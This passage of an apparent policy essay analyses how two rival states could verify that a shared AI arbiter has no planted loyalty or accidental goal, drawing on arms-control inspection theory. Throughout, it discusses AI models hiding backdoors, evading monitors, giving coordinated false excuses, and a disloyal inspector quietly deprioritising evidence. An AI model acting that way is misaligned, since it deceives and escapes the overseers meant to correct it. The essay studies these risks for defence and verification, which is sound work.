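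AI systems that build other AI systems can also pass on goals that nobody planted. The Decoder quotes a warning from Anthropic that rare cases of misalignment could compound as AI builds AI, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

### How a planted loyalty would differ from an accidental goal

An arbiter loyal to A would have to keep track of what A wants. A's government may change, or its leaders may decide that they would rather lose a small case than endanger the treaty. If the arbiter relied on messages from A to follow such changes, it would need some way to recognise them, and B could try to exploit this by impersonating A. B's auditors might put a fake private instruction from A's leaders into a test filing and see whether the ruling changes. This could work if the arbiter recognised A by its writing style or by facts that few outsiders know. It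 would fail if the arbiter required A's digital signature, which B couldn't forge. The test might also miss an arbiter with an accidental goal, because there might be no one whose instructions it follows.

An arbiter loyal to state A would also have A's support. A could lobby to widen the arbiter's powers, argue against tests that might expose the loyalty, and supply other models with the same loyalty. An AI with an accidental goal would start without such an ally, though in the Consensus-1 story two such AIs find each other.

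An arbiter loyal to A would have little reason to do anything that ruined A or appalled A's leaders, so it would not kill everyone. An arbiter with an accidental goal might have no such limit, so it could be more dangerous to both states, even though B would probably lose more disputes under a loyal arbiter.

A takes a risk by planting a loyalty, because the training it uses might instil some other goal instead. A might then hand power to an arbiter that only appears loyal to it, and both states would lose. This gives A a reason to want good tests for hidden goals, and the same tests might expose the planted loyalty. But some leaders might accept a high risk of failure for a small chance of controlling the most powerful AI in the world.

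### When B's models are weaker than A's

Suppose A's models are a year ahead of B's. If B's best model reads a training program that A's models wrote and reports no problem, it may have failed to understand the program. B could ask A's model to explain it, but would have no reason to trust the explanation.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argued that even an untrusted model can be useful, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. If a stronger model has to follow rules that are easy to enforce, a weaker one may be able to stop it from getting a lie through.

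Shulman's suggested rules include stating a hypothesis before an experiment (preregistration), filming the experiment, giving consistent answers, and submitting to cross-examination. For example, A's model might propose new scoring code that it says will shorten the arbiter's reasoning. B's model would ask for a numerical prediction of how the code will affect rulings in each state's favor. Both sides would record the answer before B chose the test cases, then run the test on camera at the shared site. If rulings in A's favor increased by more than the model had predicted, its explanation would be wrong or incomplete, and B could reject the code without knowing what caused the discrepancy.

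B could also question several copies of A's model separately. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one about its earlier research. The copies all give the same excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But they contradict each other on detailed follow-up questions because they can't coordinate their answers. Real copies might be better prepared, particularly if A had trained them with a shared story.

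Shulman's evidence for preregistration comes from human science. He said that about half the studies in prestigious journals replicate, while studies that journals accepted from a preregistered plan, before anyone knew the results, seemed to hold up about as well as they should. He acknowledged that some researchers might invent data instead, which filming would make harder.

The evidence from AI is less settled. Shulman cited an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had GPT-4 try to put backdoors in its solutions to programming problems. The researchers tested ways to get correct solutions without letting a backdoor through, and in Shulman's view they made some progress but did not fully succeed. In AISI's sandbox tests, the newest model evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones in the weakest sandbox, but rarely when an escape took the most complicated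 steps. This fits Shulman's idea that a stronger model is easier to catch if it has to do more in the open, though the monitor could not cross-examine the models.

Cross-examination also works better on what A's model claims than on what it leaves out. If B asks whether the arbiter favours A under any condition, "no" is a claim about every possible case, and no short argument can prove it. A's model could also mislead B by arranging true facts so that B draws a false conclusion, which Shulman said is how flawed journalism often works. In a close dispute, A's model could probably produce a reasonable argument for either ruling.

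B could refuse any part of the arbiter that A's model can't explain in terms B's model can check. This might make the arbiter less capable. In *AI 2027*, researchers replace Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read, and it speeds up AI research by 20 times instead of 70. Those numbers are guesses, but B might reasonably accept a similar loss, because trust matters more than capability in an arbiter. Shulman expected his approach to bridge only part of the gap between the two sides, perhaps including some of the critical questions.

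### Enough labour to read everything

The pretraining data that would take one person more than 80,000 years to read would take an AI model only days. Reading takes about

computing operations ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens,

or a third as many as training a model of the same size on the same text. A reader with 10 billion weights could therefore go through all 15 trillion tokens for about 3% of the compute used to pretrain the arbiter, or three days on the whole cluster. B could be far more thorough with the post-training cases. If each of the 5,000 cases that A supplied were 10,000 tokens long, a model ten times the arbiter's size could read each one a hundred times for about 0.1% of the pretraining compute.

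Shulman expected AI to make this kind of checking cheap enough for a watchdog organisation to examine a billion claims. B could likewise have a model examine every line of the training software and write tests for it. But this kind of reading wouldn't catch a bias that appears only across many examples, or one that the model can't recognise.

It would also produce many false alarms. If the pretraining data came to 15 billion documents and the reader wrongly flagged one in 10,000, B would have 1.5 million documents to examine. Anthropic already has to sort AI activity on this scale. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, and about 50 of the highest priority go to human reviewers, according to IT之家. At 50 a week, B's reviewers would need nearly 600 years to examine all 1.5 million documents. Other AI systems would have to decide which documents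 people saw, so a disloyal one could protect A just by giving the important documents a low priority.

B needs an inspector it has good reason to trust. Even if A's models are better, B would be safer building a weaker inspector from its own data, on chips it trusts, than buying one of A's models or training its own model on their answers. Either of those could let A influence the inspection, even through answers that look harmless. Building the inspector is easier than building the arbiter, because A has no right to take part in the inspector's construction. B could then hide known faults in the files and check whether the inspector reported them. If the inspector missed faults it had easily found in other tests, B would have reason to investigate it.

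A would also need its own inspector, and both inspectors could check the same material. Shulman thought that agreement between models trained by opposing factions could be very persuasive, as when scientists of different religions reach the same conclusions about dinosaurs. But the designers of Consensus-1 also agreed, and agreement is more persuasive when the inspectors couldn't coordinate. A and B should therefore keep the inspectors apart until both have submitted their findings, and should not let either communicate privately with the models that build the arbiter.

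AI might also help B question people. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could produce a reliable lie detector, which doesn't exist today, and that states could use it to ask officials whether they were breaking a treaty. They expect politicians to resist because the detector would also limit politicians' own ability to lie. B could use it to ask A's engineers whether they had planted a loyalty, but an engineer whose AI assistant had planted one unprompted could truthfully answer no.

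## How sure would each party need to be?

Some doubt about the arbiter will remain however many checks B runs. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s study by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, explains that no amount of evidence can prove a state never broke a treaty, though evidence can prove that it did. B therefore has to decide how much doubt it can accept, and A has to do the same about B.

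### The acceptance threshold

Suppose an honest arbiter is worth G to B, a corrupt one costs B an amount L, and having no arbiter is worth 0. If q is the chance that the arbiter is corrupt, accepting it is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × L.

This is positive only if

q < G ÷ (G + L).

If L equals G, B can accept any risk below 50%. If L is 99 times G, q has to be below 1%.

The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much power the arbiter has. Suppose limits on its payments cap B's possible loss, L, at $150 million, and an honest arbiter would be worth $1 billion to B, which is G. B should accept the arbiter unless q is above 87%. If the arbiter could instead shut down B's data centres or weapons, B might lose its independence, so L could be thousands of times G. Limiting the arbiter's powers would lower L, but also G.

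### What clean checks can do

The earlier calculation for a clean audit works for any check. If p is B's suspicion beforehand and d is the chance that the check would find a loyalty, a clean result leaves

q = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

With several independent checks, B multiplies their chances of missing the loyalty and uses the product in place of 1 − d. The results below are for checks that each catch 80% of loyalties.

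| Clean checks | q if B starts at 50% | q if B starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

A very suspicious B would need three such checks to bring its suspicion below 1%, and a less suspicious B would need two. But 80% is optimistic for audits of the finished model. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded 58% of the time, and at that rate B would need six independent checks to go from 50% to below 1%. At the 22% average for the hardest models, it would need 19.

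B also has to count only the checks that apply to the same kind of attack. Repeating the training exactly can expose a hidden stage but not poison in the approved data. If each of B's three checks covers a different kind of attack, only one of them can catch any given loyalty, and q falls from 50% to about 17%.

### Checks that fail together

The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently, but the evidence gives B little reason to expect this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who didn't know the principal's name used five different methods to collect 3,150 answers from seven altered models, without a single detection. All five methods failed because the auditors lacked that name. B would know the likely principal, but its tests might still all fail together if none of them included the condition that activates the loyalty.

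Suppose each of B's three checks catches 80% of loyalties overall, but one loyalty in ten escapes all of them. Three clean results then lower q from 50% to about 9%, and further checks with the same blind spot would barely lower it further. To get below 1%, B would have to be about 99% sure that A had no way to plant a loyalty that escapes every check. A would also be looking for such a method, so B can't assume that A would find the blind spot only by chance.

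If B is so distrustful that it believes A would plant only a loyalty certain to pass the checks, then d is 0, q stays equal to p, and B learns nothing from clean checks. SIPRI describes this way of thinking during the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, when John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor took the lack of evidence of large Soviet missile deployments as a sign that such deployments were about to happen. B can guard against this by writing down, before each check, how likely an arbiter secretly loyal to A would be to pass it. If such an arbiter would be certain to pass, B should spend its money on a different check.

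### False alarms

A check can also flag an arbiter that has no hidden loyalty. Suppose B runs ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At least one will go off about 40% of the time even if A has done nothing wrong. If A also runs ten such checks for loyalties to B, and neither party has planted one, all 20 checks will come back clear only about 36% of the time.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, criticises American intelligence agencies for rating their methods by detection alone. Under a system the US defense secretary described in 1979, a method was rated "high confidence" if it had at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill points out that a checker could get a perfect score by treating any evidence, however weak, as a sign of a violation.

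After an alarm, B should calculate

new odds of a loyalty = old odds × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate).

O'Neill's main result is that better checks can leave the checker less certain after an alarm. Suppose B's first set of checks detects 60% of loyalties and has a 10% false-alarm rate, and B thinks there is a 30% chance that A would risk planting one. An alarm raises B's estimate of the chance that A planted one to 72%. B then improves the checks to 90% detection and 5% false alarms. A knows this, so the chance that it would try falls to 5%. An alarm now raises B's estimate to only 49%. The better checks are still worth having because they make A much less likely to cheat.

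B could not accept the arbiter with q at 49%, but abandoning the project at the first alarm would be a mistake. If two more independent checks of the same quality found nothing, q would fall to about 1%. The states should agree on these follow-up checks in advance, since an accusation can do lasting damage. SIPRI cites "yellow rain", an alleged chemical weapon that American officials linked to the Soviet Union, and argues that even conclusive proof of a natural cause would not have undone all the harm to relations.

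### A planter who weighs the risks

So far p has been a number that B guesses. But A decides whether to plant a loyalty, and its decision depends partly on B's checks. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections.

Let W be what A gains from a loyalty that B doesn't find, and S what A loses if B does find it. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that a state in this position will comply if

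chance of escaping detection < S ÷ (S + W).

If the loyalty would be worth four times the penalty to A, B's checks have to catch it more than 80% of the time to deter A. Three independent checks that each catch it 80% of the time would deter A even if the loyalty were worth 100 times the penalty. Good checks can help B even if they never find a loyalty, because deterring A lowers p.

This depends on tampering carrying a penalty. If the states only go back to the last matching checkpoint after each unexplained mismatch, A loses little by trying repeatedly. B might ask both states to pay a large deposit, which a state forfeits if the panel of human judges finds that it tampered. But false alarms could cost honest states their deposits too, and if that happens nearly as often as dishonest states lose theirs, the deposit gives A little reason to be honest.

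B also has to keep checking. Avenhaus illustrates the difficulty with ticket inspectors in Munich. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would collect no fines and the city would be tempted to dismiss them, and then passengers would stop paying. In the model, the two sides settle at a point where some passengers still travel without a ticket. False alarms create the same problem in a treaty, because an inspector who trusts the other side gets only trouble from checking it. In the stable outcome,

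chance of cheating = 1 ÷ (1 + K × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate),

where K is the extra harm to the inspector from missing a violation instead of catching it, divided by the harm from a false alarm. If K is 10, and the checks have 80% detection and 10% false alarms, A cheats about 1.2% of the time.

Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to commit publicly to checking every time and to announce how strict the checks will be. If they are strict enough, A does best by complying. B would prefer to keep its test cases secret, but the treaty could set the number of checks and the rule for raising an alarm without revealing the cases.

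### Why a final handover weakens deterrence

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state from cheating unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The injured state might respond politically, rebuild the forces it would have had without the treaty, or go further. In a later passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, Ikle also doubted that democracies would always manage to respond. The foundation, a conservative American think tank, used his argument to accuse the US government of letting Soviet violations go unpunished.

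Before the handover, B can respond to a planted loyalty by refusing to go ahead. Afterwards, the arbiter may control the escrow money, the inspections or even the weapons B would need to respond. S could then fall to almost nothing just as W peaks, so only near-perfect checks before the handover would deter A.

Suppose B's checks before the handover catch 80% of hidden loyalties. If the handover is final, these checks deter A only when the loyalty is worth less than four times the penalty. Suppose instead that B can still withdraw afterwards, and that each yearly check has a 20% chance of finding a loyalty that earlier checks missed. Over five years, the chance of catching A rises to about 93%. If B can still impose the full penalty and cancel A's gains, this would deter A even from a loyalty worth 14 times the penalty. Harack and colleagues also note that frequent rounds of verification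 can make cooperation more stable.

### When both states are tempted

B might plant a loyalty too, perhaps only as insurance against A. The payoffs in Wei Dai's game show how checks affect that choice. Two honest builders get 3 each. If only one secretly plants a loyalty, that builder gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both succeed in planting one, they get 1 each. Suppose also that a builder caught planting gets 0, that an honest builder gets 1 when the project collapses, and that there are no false alarms.

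If A is honest, B gets 3 for honesty and 5 × (1 − d) for planting, so honesty is better for B when d is above 40%. If A plants, B gets d for honesty and 1 − d for planting, so honesty is better when d is above 50%. Between 40% and 50%, each state will do whatever it expects the other to do. Above 50%, honesty is better for both, whatever they expect.

Those stakes are low. If secret control of the arbiter were worth 300 instead of 5, d would have to exceed 99% even for a state that trusted the other. Each state must also believe that the other faces equally good checks. If A's models are far ahead of B's, A may expect to hide a loyalty from B and to catch any that B plants.

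### Detecting a breach in time

American arms negotiators addressed the problem of imperfect checks with a standard called "effective verification", the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze described it this way in December 1987, in an address defending the new INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Nitze had led the American delegation when the treaty talks began, and his address appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). O'Neill attributes much the same standard to the earlier Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations.

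Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time would offer hope of ruling this out, and the United States didn't want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviets couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing, so the missiles would have little military value.

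This argument applies poorly to a hidden loyalty, which needs no troops or bases and can work at full strength from the first day. A would want to test the loyalty first, as the Soviets would have wanted to test their missiles. Joint custody of every checkpoint could make testing harder, but A could still practise on a similar model at home.

Timing matters as well. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies inspections with a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For the arbiter, B needs

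time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is permanent.

A weak arbiter could pass this test. If a tilt wins A five extra rulings a year, each worth $10 million, A gains $50 million a year. A $200 million penalty would leave A worse off if B proved the tilt within four years, and B has a good chance of noticing it within three. Someone other than the arbiter would have to impose that penalty.

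A powerful arbiter would probably fail the test. If a single ruling could let A build a decisive lead in AI, or disable B's defences, the harm could be permanent before B had any suspicious results to study. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about limits on AI training. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery is too late to serve as a warning.

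The states would also have to agree on what counts as significant. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not scientific calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A and B might similarly bar the arbiter from making any decision that B couldn't correct in time.

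### Agreements that the states can undo

Some of the most prominent proposals of 2026 rely on keeping a deal reversible. Daniel Kokotajlo describes one of them, his team's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). It proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together. If the deal broke down, new data centres built under it would have to be put out of use so that neither side could use them to race ahead. Each state's chips would depend on a switch that its rival controlled. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without bloodshed. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5% to 20%.

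Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether the states could undo the deal. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, so a state that cheated could then improve its AI about 25 times as fast as before the deal. Detection that took several days might be too slow. The victim might also decide not to retaliate, because if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would lose its own. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* also considers a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

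Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also give an AI enforcer irreversible powers. A hidden loyalty in it could then be disastrous, which is the risk that reversibility was supposed to reduce.

A handover would be reversible if A and B kept their own satellites, inspectors and defences working and gave the arbiter no control over them. Either state could then withdraw and return to its earlier position. This would be expensive, and A could also withdraw whenever it expected to lose a case, but each state could accept the handover with much less certainty that the arbiter was uncorrupted. If L is 99 times G, and B could undo a corrupt handover nine times in ten before it did serious harm, the expected loss from a corrupt handover would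 fall to about 10 times G. B could then accept a q of up to about 9%. Two independent 80% checks would be enough even if B started at 50%.

### What the arbiter has to beat

So far, having no arbiter has been worth 0, but B might have a better alternative or a much worse one. If that alternative is worth T, B should accept the arbiter only if

q < (G − T) ÷ (G + L).

With L still 99 times G, the threshold changes as follows.

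| B's best alternative | Value, T | Highest q that B can accept |
|---|---|---|
| A good treaty that the states enforce themselves | 0.9 × G | 0.1% |
| A weaker treaty of that kind | 0.5 × G | 0.5% |
| No deal, with little harm | 0 | 1% |
| No deal, leading to a costly arms race | −9 × G | 10% |
| No deal, leading to a probable catastrophe | −49 × G | 50% |

A treaty that its members enforce themselves is a serious alternative to an AI arbiter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. The coalition's members could make mistakes or fail to act, but they would not have to hand their power to a model that nobody fully understands. The arbiter would be most useful where a victim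 might hesitate to punish a violation, as Ikle and Forethought both fear.

The states may not be able to get a binding treaty of either kind. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks a treaty with real force is probably out of reach for now. He recommends that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, while sharing some testing methods and learning how seriously the other takes the risks. This requires little trust and neither country gives up any control, though he accepts that it may not be enough.

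A and B would also have different thresholds. A is stronger and could more easily enforce a treaty by itself, so it has less reason to accept an arbiter it doubts. B may be more willing to take the risk because it has more to fear from a race. A could exploit this by making the race look more dangerous, or by blocking a self-enforced treaty, until B was willing to accept weaker checks. The arms race in *AI 2027* similarly makes both governments more willing to accept Consensus-1, which they can't properly inspect.
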